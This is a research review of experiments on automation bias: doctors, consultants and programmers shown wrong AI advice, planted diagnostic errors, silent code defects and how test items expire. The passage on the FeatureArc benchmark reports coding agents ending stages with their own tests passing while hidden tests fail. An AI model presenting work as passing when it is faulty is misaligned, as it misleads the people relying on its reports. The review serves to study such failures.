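An average gain can also hide people whom the AI misled. In BCG's own account of the experiment, *GenAI Doesn’t Just Increase Productivity. It Expands Capabilities*, Sack, Krayer and colleagues (2024) say that consultants with ChatGPT were more likely to be led astray on the prediction task than those without it. They explain that ChatGPT tended to get the goal wrong when people pasted in the whole task. Yet the group with ChatGPT had a better average score and was 15 points more likely to choose and apply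 suitable machine-learning methods. They don't say how many people ChatGPT misled, so readers can't separate that loss from the overall gain.

Using ChatGPT also seems to have made consultants worse at predicting when it would fail. After the tasks, both groups estimated how likely GPT-4 was to solve seven other problems. GPT-4 couldn't solve four of them, including splitting a restaurant bill and choosing the best move in a game of noughts and crosses. On these four, consultants who had used ChatGPT gave estimates 5 to 10 points higher than those who hadn't. The ChatGPT users had also been trained to prompt it, so it's unclear whether the training or using ChatGPT made them overconfident. Consultants who were overconfident before the experiment gained slightly less from ChatGPT than the others, but they still did much better with it than without it.

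## Studies of doctors given wrong AI advice

Medical researchers have an advantage over people who write business cases, because hospitals keep scans and records of patients whose diagnosis later became clear. A researcher can take one of these cases, leave out the outcome and pair it with a false AI reading. If a doctor accepts the reading, the researcher knows it is a mistake because the correct diagnosis was established before the study.

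Researchers usually plant false AI readings because good systems make few mistakes, and specialists don't have time to read enough scans to come across many real ones. This also lets researchers choose whether the AI misses a disease or reports one that isn't there. They can't plant errors in the care of patients who still need treatment, so most studies use old scans or written cases, called vignettes.

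A few studies have used errors that an AI system actually made. *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* describes a 2021 trial in which 22 physicians read 16 vignettes based on real patients. Half of the physicians also saw an AI's list of ten possible diagnoses for each vignette. The list left out the confirmed diagnosis for eight of the 16.

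### What makes a false reading believable

Specialists will reject an absurd reading, so planted errors must be ones a competent system might make. Harmless features that resemble disease are a good source of such errors. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, the AI's false alarms included an artery with a funnel-shaped origin and another that divides and rejoins. Both are normal variations that can look like an aneurysm, a bulge in the artery wall.

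Researchers can also give doctors a false explanation. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* did this by shuffling the patient factors that supposedly explained a recommended dose. Experts then checked that none of the new combinations matched a rare but plausible clinical situation, because a match would have made the explanation right by accident.

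Subtle errors are more realistic, but specialists are more likely to disagree about whether they are errors. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* avoided this problem by making its unsafe treatment recommendations deliberately extreme. The paper acknowledges that there is no agreed point at which a recommendation becomes unsafe. It treats its results as a lower bound, since doctors would probably follow borderline advice more often.

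### False categories on mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each one a BI-RADS category, a standard rating on which 1 and 2 mean benign, 3 is uncertain, and 4 and 5 suggest cancer. For each mammogram, they also saw a category that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

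| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists scored within three percentage points of each other when the AI's suggestions were correct, but the very experienced group was more than twice as accurate as the inexperienced group when the suggestions were wrong. Testing them only on cases the AI read correctly would have shown almost no difference between the least and most experienced radiologists.

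The study has no unaided readings, so it can't show how many of the 12 mammograms each group would have rated correctly alone. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes accuracy as falling when the suggestions were wrong. But each radiologist saw right and wrong suggestions on different mammograms, so some of the 60-point gap could come from differences in difficulty. The wrong suggestions almost certainly caused much of it, because difficulty would have to differ enormously to explain a gap that large. The review also warns against applying the figures to practice, since the system was simulated and was wrong on 12 of the 40 later cases.

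The scoring rule also affects the results. If only an exact match counts, a radiologist who changes an answer from category 1 to category 2 is marked wrong, even though both mean benign. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainee doctors, grouped the categories by what a doctor would do next. It counted automation bias only when a trainee's answer matched the AI's wrong suggestion, which excludes unrelated mistakes.

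### A biased model and its explanations

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published a larger experiment in the medical journal JAMA in 2023. According to The Hospitalist, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states each read nine vignettes about patients with acute respiratory failure. For each patient, they judged separately whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were present. They read two vignettes without help, then six with an AI's predictions, and one with advice from a hypothetical colleague.

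The researchers created the errors by training models to be biased. One model gave patients aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia, according to Malcom and Smith's University of Michigan account, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see explanations as well as predictions. The explanations were heatmaps showing which parts of the chest X-ray had influenced the model. For the biased models, the heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, which gave clinicians a visible reason to distrust the prediction.

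Clinicians were right on 73% of their unaided judgements. The table gives the change from that baseline in percentage points.

| AI model | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Explanations did not significantly reduce the harm from the biased models. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the researchers expected participants to notice the obviously irrelevant heatmaps and stop relying on the predictions. Heatmaps may be a poor warning for people who don't interpret X-rays all day, and radiologists might have made better use of them.

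The unaided vignettes always came first, so practice or tiredness could have affected the comparison with the baseline, though neither would easily explain why accuracy rose with one kind of model and fell with the other. A more important limitation is that baseline accuracy was only 73% on what were effectively yes-or-no judgements, where guessing would give about 50%. Some clinicians who accepted a wrong prediction probably had no firm answer of their own.

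### Errors planted in ChatGPT's advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested whether doctors who had learned about AI's weaknesses would still be misled by it. The 44 participants, all in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate a model's output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult both conventional resources and recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o).

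The researchers randomly assigned half of the doctors to receive recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six vignettes, and the other half to receive recommendations without planted errors. The trial's registration, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, specifies subtle, clinically significant errors that trained doctors should be able to identify.

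Three doctors graded the diagnostic reasoning in the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. The group given planted errors averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the other group. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points, with a plausible range of 8.3 to 19.7. The groups also differed by an adjusted 18.3 points in how often participants' first-choice diagnosis was right.

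These averages cover all six vignettes, but the AI advice contained errors for only three. If those errors had no effect on the other three, the loss on the vignettes with wrong advice was about 28 points for reasoning and 37 for the first-choice diagnosis. Participants could choose whether to consult the advice, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The effect on those who read it was therefore probably larger.

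Part of the difference may come from missing out on good advice, which the comparison group had, rather than from being misled by the planted errors. Suppose doctors would score 75% on a vignette alone, 90% with right advice and 60% with wrong advice. The two advised groups would differ by 30 points, but wrong advice would lower scores by only 15 points compared with working alone. The trial can't separate these effects because it had no unaided group. It also doesn't show whether training helped, because everyone received it.

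### Explanations that depend on trust

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tried to reduce overreliance by changing what doctors saw when they trusted the AI most. They recruited 20 doctors online for each version of the experiment. Each doctor diagnosed 30 synthetic patients from a list of symptoms and four possible conditions. The wrong options were the most likely alternatives for each patient, so the AI's mistakes were plausible.

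Doctors diagnosed each case, saw a simulated AI's diagnosis and confidence percentage, and could then change their answer. They then learned the correct diagnosis and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The doctors were 74% accurate on their own, and the AI was 71% accurate.

When a wrong AI diagnosis differed from their first answer, doctors switched to it 26% of the time if their trust in the AI was high and 8% of the time if it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of correct AI diagnoses that differed from their own, compared with 40% otherwise. Trust wasn't randomly assigned, so doctors who trusted the AI more may have differed in other ways, such as being less sure of their own diagnoses.

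The researchers randomly assigned the explanations. Some doctors saw reasons the AI might be wrong whenever their trust rose above 8, and reasons supporting its diagnosis whenever their trust fell below 5. These doctors made more accurate final decisions than doctors who got no explanations or only one of the two kinds. Showing supporting reasons on every case made doctors less accurate, perhaps because many of those reasons supported wrong diagnoses.

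This is encouraging, but a hospital couldn't easily copy it. Doctors don't normally rate their trust after every patient, and Srinivasan and Thomason could not reliably infer trust from behaviour. The AI's stated confidence also matched its accuracy, so a diagnosis it gave with 95% confidence was rarely wrong. Deceptively hard items lack a low confidence score to warn users that the AI may be wrong.

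Finding out what happened to patients may not be enough to make doctors sceptical of AI advice. Khusainov (2026), in the Russian outlet Medical Insider, describes two online experiments by Vinas, Blanco and Matute in which 223 doctors treated imaginary patients with a new drug. An AI labelled each patient as more or less likely to respond. Doctors often followed the wrong labels even though they learned after each decision whether the patient had recovered.

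### Natural errors in 2026 studies

Reviews published in 2026 found that doctors with language models did better on average than doctors alone on several measures of diagnosis. *AI Consilium* (2026), which summarises these reviews, adds that the size of the benefit varied and the risk of bias was substantial. Two studies from the same year measured what happened when a working AI system made its own mistakes. They are better evidence of how doctors respond to real errors than studies in which researchers planted the errors.

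#### Dermatologists and citations

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested 46 physicians working in dermatology on 16 multiple-choice questions each. The assistant searched guidelines and a textbook. Llama-4 Scout, an open-weight model, then chose an answer and listed the passages it had used. The physicians answered alone, then saw the model's answer and judged whether each passage supported it. Finally, they kept or changed their own answer.

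Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The counts in the paper also make it possible to separate the model's right and wrong answers.

| Model's answer | Decisions | Physicians right before advice | Physicians right after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 644 | 73.4% | 89.6% |
| Wrong | 92 | 52.2% | 33.7% |
| All | 736 | 70.8% | 82.6% |

Where the model was wrong, physicians' accuracy fell by 18.5 points. They had also found those questions harder to begin with, answering only 52.2% correctly. In 17 of the 48 cases (35%) where the physician started with the right answer and the model disagreed, the physician changed it.

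No group reconsidered its answers without advice, so some of these changes might have happened anyway. But when the model's answer matched a physician's right answer, physicians changed theirs in only six of 473 cases. Seeing a matching answer would itself discourage changes, but the difference is large enough to suggest that the wrong advice caused most of the harmful ones.

Physicians kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%) when they thought that none of the cited passages supported the model's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 (34.8%) when they thought that at least one did. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a passage about the right disease or drug can look like proof even when it doesn't establish the answer.

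The citations may not have caused this difference. Physicians rated the passages after seeing the model's answer, so those it had already persuaded may have been more likely to see support for it. The groups are also small, and the 34.8% could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 53%. To find out whether the citations mattered, researchers would need to randomly assign good and poor citations to right and wrong answers, as Chanda and colleagues recommend.

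#### Family doctors and a live assistant

Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, used conversations instead of written cases. Thirteen family doctors in Madrid held 260 spoken consultations with patients played by a language model. In 140 of them, an assistant built on GPT-4o listened and displayed possible diagnoses. In the other 120, the assistant ran without showing the doctor anything.

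In some consultations, the researchers ran the assistant in the background and hid its suggestions from the doctor, which gave them a comparison that most medical studies lack. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (56.9%) where it was visible and 19 of 47 (40.4%) where it was hidden. About 70% of the agreement in the visible group might therefore have occurred without the advice, so the 56.9% figure alone may overstate how often doctors copied the assistant's errors.

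The remaining difference, 17 points after adjustment, could be due to chance. The plausible range runs from about −3 to +37, so the study is consistent with considerable overreliance or with none. The assistant's help did increase how often doctors had the right diagnosis among their top three, from an adjusted 62.3% to 74.6%.

On the easiest quarter of cases, though, doctors with the assistant did 7.7 points worse than doctors without it. Cusacovich and colleagues defined easy cases as those on which their unassisted doctors had done well. Some of those scores were probably lucky, which would make the assisted doctors look worse by comparison, so the result may not mean that AI does most harm where people need it least. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant.

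Both systems used models well behind the best available in late 2026. On the dermatology benchmark, the same search system answered 93% of questions correctly with GPT-5 and about 87% with Llama-4 Scout. A stronger model would therefore give fewer wrong answers, but these studies don't show whether doctors would catch a larger or smaller share of them.

### What counts as the right diagnosis

A confirmed diagnosis can be a poor standard for judging whether a doctor relied too much on AI. A biopsy may eventually prove that a patient had a rare disease, even though a careful doctor with only the first day's notes would have diagnosed a common one. If the AI also suggests the common disease, a doctor who agrees has made a reasonable judgement, but it is counted as overreliance.

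Researchers can reduce this problem by giving credit for the best diagnosis that the doctor's information supports. Cusacovich and colleagues accepted a broader category when a family doctor could not have distinguished the exact subtype. They chose vignettes that a panel of seven physicians had validated, and three other physicians graded each diagnosis without knowing whether the doctor had seen the AI's suggestion. Synthetic patients like those in *Adjust for Trust* have an undisputed diagnosis by construction, but the realism of their symptoms depends on the program that generated them.

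### Missed disease and false alarms

Accuracy gives equal weight to a missed cancer and an unnecessary follow-up scan, although the two mistakes aren't equally serious. Medical researchers therefore report sensitivity, the share of people with a disease whom doctors identify, and specificity, the share of people without it whom doctors correctly clear. In Jabbour's study, biased predictions mainly lowered specificity, meaning that clinicians diagnosed conditions that patients didn't have.

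False alarms and false all-clears may also mislead doctors in different ways. A doctor can inspect and reject a mark on a scan, but has to search the whole image to find something the AI missed. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that radiologists' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI failed to flag a cancer, and they spent less time looking at the cancers. If those were cancers the AI really tends to miss, they may also have been harder for people to see.

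Experience seems to protect better against false alarms, at least in the aneurysm study. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of the scans on which the AI raised a false alarm as unremarkable when reading without AI, but only 23% with it. The figure for moderately experienced readers fell from 60% to 47%, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 63%. The study had only nine readers and 30 readings at each level of experience, so the pattern needs testing in a larger study.

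#### More disease than a clinic sees

Few people who attend screening have cancer, so researchers add extra cancer cases to their reading sets to make it practical to measure sensitivity. However, readers may become quicker to suspect cancer when they see so much of it. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used equal numbers of mammograms with and without cancer. Radiologists read the set without AI, then again with it at least six weeks later.

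A balanced set also understates false alarms relative to missed cancers when the disease is rare. Suppose wrong AI advice lowers both sensitivity and specificity by 10 points. In a set of 50 cancers and 50 healthy scans, doctors would miss five more cancers and raise five more false alarms. Among 10,000 people screened, of whom 50 have cancer, they would still miss five more cancers but raise 995 more false alarms. Researchers can recalculate these totals for a real clinic if they report sensitivity and specificity separately, but not if they report only overall accuracy.

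In most of these studies, the AI also makes more errors than a good system would, so doctors who notice several may become more careful than they would be at work.

### Do written cases exaggerate deference?

Doctors reading a vignette have no patient in front of them. They usually can't ask another question, order a test or consult a colleague, and nobody suffers if they are wrong. They may therefore accept advice more easily than they would at work. The Hospitalist lists the web-based format among the limitations of Jabbour's study.

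The best evidence that doctors defer to wrong readings when real patients bear the consequences comes from electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity that machines have interpreted automatically for decades. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease consultation, cites a study of recordings that software had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm or blood clotting.

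That doesn't confirm the size of the effects in vignettes. The rate of one quarter is lower than the radiologists' rates in Dratsch's study, but the tasks, software and doctors all differed, and nobody has compared the same errors in both settings. The electrocardiogram software also predates language models, which can generate arguments for their wrong answers.

Doctors in real practice also face pressures that vignettes leave out, some of which favour deferring to the AI. They are often short of time, and they may worry about how a disagreement with the AI would look in court. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports research suggesting that overriding an AI could make a doctor more likely to lose a malpractice suit.

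## Studies of programmers given faulty AI code

Researchers can measure overreliance more easily with code than with diagnoses or business advice, because they can run the code and compare the result with one they know is right. They also choose which tests the programmer sees. A silent defect is a fault that those tests don't catch but that produces wrong results on other inputs. To find it, the programmer has to read the code closely or try an input that triggers it.

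Coding agents, which are AI systems that edit files and run programs on their own, produce such faults even when researchers don't plant them. *FeatureArc* (2026) is a benchmark in which agents add features to software in stages. The agents' own tests were passing at the end of 73.8% of stages, but only 52.7% of those stages also passed the benchmark's hidden tests. So in about 35% of all stages (0.738 × 0.473), the agent finished with its own tests passing and the hidden ones failing. Some of these faults would soon become apparent. Of all the stages that failed the hidden tests, 18% did so because the tests would not compile, often because the agent had left out a function or given one the wrong inputs.

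On short tasks, an AI may make no errors for researchers to study. The AI in *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) wrote no faulty programs, so the researchers planted 46 faults, which may not resemble the ones that agents make. They also found a hidden test that required more than the written specification. A programmer can follow the specification and still fail such a test, so researchers have to check hidden tests as they would any other answer key.

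### Building a silent defect

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, planted silent defects in six short Python tasks. One task asks for a function that works out what each member owes. The function should add approved charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges. The faulty version treats a refund as a cancellation, so it ignores refunds too. With invented amounts, the results look like this:

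| One member's charges | Correct total | Faulty function's total |
|---|---|---|
| €50 approved | €50 | €50 |
| €50 approved, €20 cancelled | €50 | €50 |
| €50 approved, €50 refunded | €0 | €50 |

The faulty function passes if the supplied tests contain only cases like those in the top two rows. One test with an approved charge and an equal refund is enough to reveal the fault.

To build a similar item, a researcher starts with working code and breaks one rule stated in the instructions. The researcher then confirms that every supplied test still passes and that at least one ordinary input gives the wrong result. The refund rule is suitable because the instructions state it and a programmer can test it with two made-up charges.

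### From checking to fixing

Thirty-six people took part. Six described themselves as beginners in Python, 23 as intermediate and seven as advanced. Each did two rounds of three tasks, using an agent that wrote the code. In each round, the agent's code was correct on one task, had a silent defect on another, and visibly failed the supplied tests on the third. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs and question the agent. The instructions warned them that the supplied tests covered only basic functionality. After the first round, they learned how their three solutions had done.

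Dissanayake and colleagues had usable results for 71 silent-defect tasks, and participants fixed the fault in 28 of them (39%). The researchers also coded what participants did before submitting their work, so readers can see where the other attempts went wrong.

| How far the participant got | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the supplied tests alone | 6 |
| Checked further, but only in a general way | 23 |
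| Tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the fault but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the fault but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the fault | 28 |

Participants did some checking beyond the supplied tests in 65 of the 71 tasks (91.5%), but much of it could not have helped them find the fault. Some reran the example they had been given or asked the agent to "check" its own code. Others tried a cancelled charge in the billing task, a sensible test for which the faulty code gives the right total. Participants found evidence that could reveal the fault in only 35 tasks. In two more, they fixed the code without a targeted test.

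A researcher who counted checks would therefore have badly overestimated how well these people supervised the agent. One participant who did better noticed that the supplied example didn't test whether the function ignored capital letters, ran that test, and saw the function fail.

The overreliance rate depends on which rows of the table count as overreliance. Participants handed in faulty code in 43 of 71 tasks, or 61%. In four of those tasks, they knew about the fault but couldn't repair it, which is a lack of skill rather than overreliance. Leaving these out gives 39 of 71, or 55%. That figure still includes five tasks in which participants misread the evidence on their screens.

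#### Confidence and effort

Participants rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement. In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they gave a rating of 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence in the first round was 4.30 when they had fixed the fault and 4.12 when they had not.

Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, at least when comparing the same person's ratings across tasks. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated their checking 0.93 points higher on the one they fixed. Participants also spent longer on the tasks they got right (10.8 minutes against 5.8), though repairing a fault after finding it takes extra time. Data from eye-tracking glasses and a heart-rate watch did not reliably distinguish successes from failures.

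The study had no group that wrote the functions without AI, so it can't show how many participants would have made the same mistakes themselves. More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects, with beginners fixing 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. Some of the misses probably came from people who lacked the skill to judge the code at all. Frequent use of AI agents made no measurable difference.

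#### After a visible failure

Participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a task on which the agent's code had visibly failed, but in 1 of 11 cases when a task with correct code came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a visible failure makes people more careful, but that one success is enough to undo the effect.

This is weak evidence, because only six people were in the group with the intervening task. Fading alertness also doesn't explain the size of the drop. People who met the silent defect before the visible failure fixed it about 39% of the time, so if the failure only made people alert for a while, the group's success rate should have returned to about 39%, not fallen to 9%. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, but those six people may have been worse at spotting faults.

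### What the six tasks teach item writers

Each silent defect broke one rule, and each function was short. Participants still found some of the faults far more often than others.

| Task | Silent defect | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping classes in a room | Also merges classes that are back to back | 1 of 12 |
| List who attended each class | Drops people who attended more than one | 3 of 12 |
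| Report each machine's current status | Uses the first reading, not the latest | 4 of 12 |
| Order a waiting list | Uses a person's first listed request, not their earliest | 5 of 11 |
| Merge duplicate tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different | 6 of 12 |
| Total each member's charges | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 |

The choice of tasks could have changed the study's main result, since programmers fixed the three easiest faults in 57% of cases (20 of 35) and the three hardest in 22% (8 of 36). Participants' average confidence was between 3.8 and 4.5 on every task, so their ratings were little help in identifying which faults were hard.

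Dissanayake and colleagues say that piloting had not shown these differences. Their pilot had six people, too few to estimate a separate rate for each of six tasks. Even 12 attempts per task give only a rough estimate. The true rate could plausibly be from 47% to 91% for the billing fault and from about 1% to 35% for the back-to-back classes.

The hardest fault also shows a risk in using boundary cases. The code merges two classes when one starts just as the other ends, because it has "less than or equal to" where it should have "less than". Programmers often make this mistake themselves. Without results from programmers working without the agent, a researcher can't tell whether the 11 people who missed the fault trusted the agent too much or would have written the same line.

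Participants fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. They were no more likely to check beyond the supplied tests, but their checks were better targeted. One explained that failing a task they had felt sure about "made me think there might be a trap in the questions". Practice may also have helped. The first round is the better guide to how people behave before anyone alerts them, but even in that round the agent's code was wrong far more often than usual, on two tasks out of three.

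### Security holes, assertions and planted suggestions

#### Security holes

An earlier experiment measured overreliance without planting errors in the AI's code. Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave 33 participants access to OpenAI's Codex model and had 14 others work without it. All participants could search the web, and two-thirds were undergraduates.

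Security holes are a natural example of silent defects because insecure code usually still works. One task was to write a function that adds a student's name and age to a database. A function that pastes the name straight into a database command works for "Maria", but an attacker can enter a "name" that contains another command.

On four of the five tasks they analysed, Perry and colleagues found that participants with AI wrote insecure solutions more often than those without it. Participants with AI were also more likely to believe that their code was secure. The design's main strength is its comparison group without AI. The researchers also watched the screen recordings and traced each mistake to the AI, the web or the participant.

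The researchers also had to drop a sixth task, which asked participants to display a user's text in a browser window. It was supposed to test whether participants first removed harmful code from the text, but the wording was so vague that many of them printed the text in ways where the problem never arose.

The result may not apply to every language or model. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) contrasts it with an experiment by Sandoval and colleagues in which AI help led to only 10% more security bugs in C. Perry and colleagues' own C task gave mixed results. Codex is also long out of date, so their study is now more useful for its design than its error rates.

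#### Wrong assertions

In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) used errors that models had really made. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a function's result and raises an error if it isn't. The researchers paired each of 26 short functions with one correct and one incorrect assertion, which GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 had written for an earlier study. Three of the researchers checked every pair. 86 programmers, two-thirds of them professionals, each judged ten assertions.

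Participants recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, with confidence of about 4 out of 5 in both cases. They could tell the two apart to some extent, since they accepted fewer of the incorrect assertions (51%) than of the correct ones, but they leaned towards accepting. They were therefore not purely guessing, even though 49% is close to chance for a choice between two options.

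The largest gap came from a function that returns the numbers two lists have in common, without repeats. The incorrect assertion does not remove repeats from the first list. If that list contains 1 twice and the second contains it once, the function correctly returns a single 1, but the assertion requires two. Only 10% of participants noticed the mistake, while 92% recognised the correct assertion. Another function showed the opposite pattern: 82% spotted the incorrect assertion and 18% accepted the correct one.

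Written explanations of the assertions didn't improve accuracy overall. Explanations that left out part of what the assertion required made people less accurate than exact explanations did. They also made people more confident than those who saw no explanation. Unlike in *Looks Fine to Me*, programming experience did not predict accuracy.

The study doesn't establish that people deferred to the AI, because finding a flaw in a logical statement may simply be harder than agreeing with it, whoever wrote it. An experiment in *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026) supports this explanation. Its 385 participants accepted or rejected proposed code changes labelled as written by a human or an AI. They accepted wrong changes more often when the code was complex, but the label had no clear effect. Programmers may therefore accept an AI's mistakes largely because they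 would accept the same mistakes from a colleague. The harm to a company that relies on reviewers to catch AI errors is the same either way, but if this explanation is right, warnings about trusting AI would do little to prevent it.

#### Planted suggestions

Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *To Tab or Not to Tab*, planted much smaller errors. Their tool suggests one line of code at a time as the programmer types, and the programmer accepts a suggestion by pressing tab. Sometimes it deliberately suggests an unsuitable line, such as `count--` (which lowers a counter by one) where the student needs `count++` (which raises it by one). Fifty-five students in a first-year course used the tool on one problem without knowing about the planted lines.

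Students who accepted more suggestions with the tab key also accepted more of the planted ones (correlation 0.73). Part of this correlation is expected, because the overall acceptance rate includes the planted suggestions and someone who accepts nearly everything will accept nearly all the bad lines too. Accepting planted lines was only weakly related to how many tests the finished program passed (correlation −0.17), possibly because students corrected some of the lines later.

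This method collects many observations from each person during normal typing, which long tasks can't do. But it measures momentary lapses in attention, since a student who knows what a counter does can spot the error just by looking at the line. Finding the billing fault requires thinking of a case that nobody has tested, so a person could reject every planted line and still miss the refund case.

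### Reviewing agents' changes in large codebases

Professional developers often work with thousands of files that other people wrote. They usually review an agent's work as a pull request, a set of proposed changes that someone approves before they become part of the main code.

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who used agents in their jobs, 12 of them at one large technology company. The developers found agents' code hard to review, and some coped by treating passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, a shortcut that misses silent defects. But they also did things that short experiments leave little room for, such as setting limits on the agent beforehand, planning the work with it and watching it run. These steps might prevent some faults that a final review would miss.

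Surveys give conflicting impressions of how careful developers are. In a survey of 239 practitioners by Rahman, Alam and colleagues (*Plausible Is Not Enough*, 2026), 61% said they required more evidence to approve an AI's pull request than a person's. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), 115 of 116 respondents said they had at least once accepted AI code that later turned out to have a subtle bug, and only a quarter said they thoroughly read every line before running it. Both surveys relied on self-reports, and their results can both be true, since developers may demand more evidence but still ask for the wrong kind.

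In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026), 447 Microsoft engineers reviewed four short code snippets, three of which contained planted bugs. Telling the engineers that a snippet's author had used AI didn't change how they rated the code. Some engineers left no comments even on the faulty snippets, so partway through, the researchers began requiring at least one comment. They analysed ratings and the number of comments, not how many bugs the engineers found, so the experiment can't give a rate of overreliance.

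Adding an AI reviewer may not solve the problem. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) describes an experiment in which 29 professional developers reviewed programs with or without an automated review. According to *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), the automated reviews drew developers' attention to particular places in the code and increased the number of minor issues they found, but not the number of serious ones.

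An experiment that asks someone to examine a change can't estimate how many faults get through in real projects without any review. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that most AI-generated pull requests in their GitHub data received no review, and that AI agents did most of the reviewing on the rest.

*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) traced known bugs in real projects back to the changes that caused them and found no link between agents' pull requests and a higher risk of defects. Because this method starts from known bugs, it would miss silent defects that no one has discovered.

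Experienced developers describe treating a passing test as proof, so this tendency probably carries over from short exercises to professional work. The miss rates probably don't carry over, because the conditions differ. Large codebases are more complex, which should make wrong changes easier to accept, but professionals know their own software, have colleagues and automated tests, and face consequences if it breaks. None of these studies measured how often professionals miss a known fault in an agent's change to a large codebase, and *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) calls for controlled and field studies of automation bias in such reviews. Researchers could run one by giving developers a copy of a codebase they already maintain, planting a silent defect in an agent's pull request, and attributing the same change to a colleague for some of the developers.

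## How items go out of date and what researchers do about it

A deceptively hard item works only while the target model still makes the mistake. If a team finishes its pilot with 60 items and each model upgrade makes 40% of the remaining items stop working, the team will have 36 working items after one upgrade, about 22 after two and 13 after three. To have 20 left after three upgrades, it would need to start with about 93. To keep 60 in use, it would have to write and check 24 replacements after every upgrade.

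Some upgrades fix more than 40% of the older model's failures. Morris and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 41% of the visual puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and that its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, solved 75%. The failure rate fell from 59% to 25%, so the newer model must have solved at least 58% of the puzzles that the older one failed. People average 64.2%, which is better than the older model but worse than the newer one.

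Items built on the same trap are likely to go out of date together. Mollick (2025), in *The Shape of AI*, argues that AI companies concentrate on whatever weakness is holding their products back, and that fixing it can suddenly make many related tasks possible. For example, models could summarise a book for a presentation long before they could make attractive slides. Once Google's image generator could draw text reliably, it could produce each slide as a picture. A team whose 60 items all depend on the same weakness could therefore lose most of them in one upgrade.

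### How an item expires

An item can go out of date because a newer model solves it, or because the same model gains new tools. If the assistant gains web search, it can look up a fact that it used to make up. SimpleQA questions are especially easy to solve this way, because a trainer linked each one to a web page that supports the answer. Similarly, a tool that runs code could help the assistant get a date calculation right. Researchers therefore need to retest their items when an assistant's tools change, even if the model's name stays the same.

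Publishing an item lets other researchers check it, but later models may train on the published answer. Testing can expose items too, because typing a question into a hosted chatbot sends it to the company. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) cites an audit of 255 studies of ChatGPT, which found that researchers had exposed about 4.7 million benchmark samples to the models within a year. Exposure doesn't prove that a model learned the answers. Researchers can investigate by changing an item's names and numbers but keeping its logic. If the model solves the original and fails the altered version, it has probably memorised the answer, and the altered version still works as a trap.

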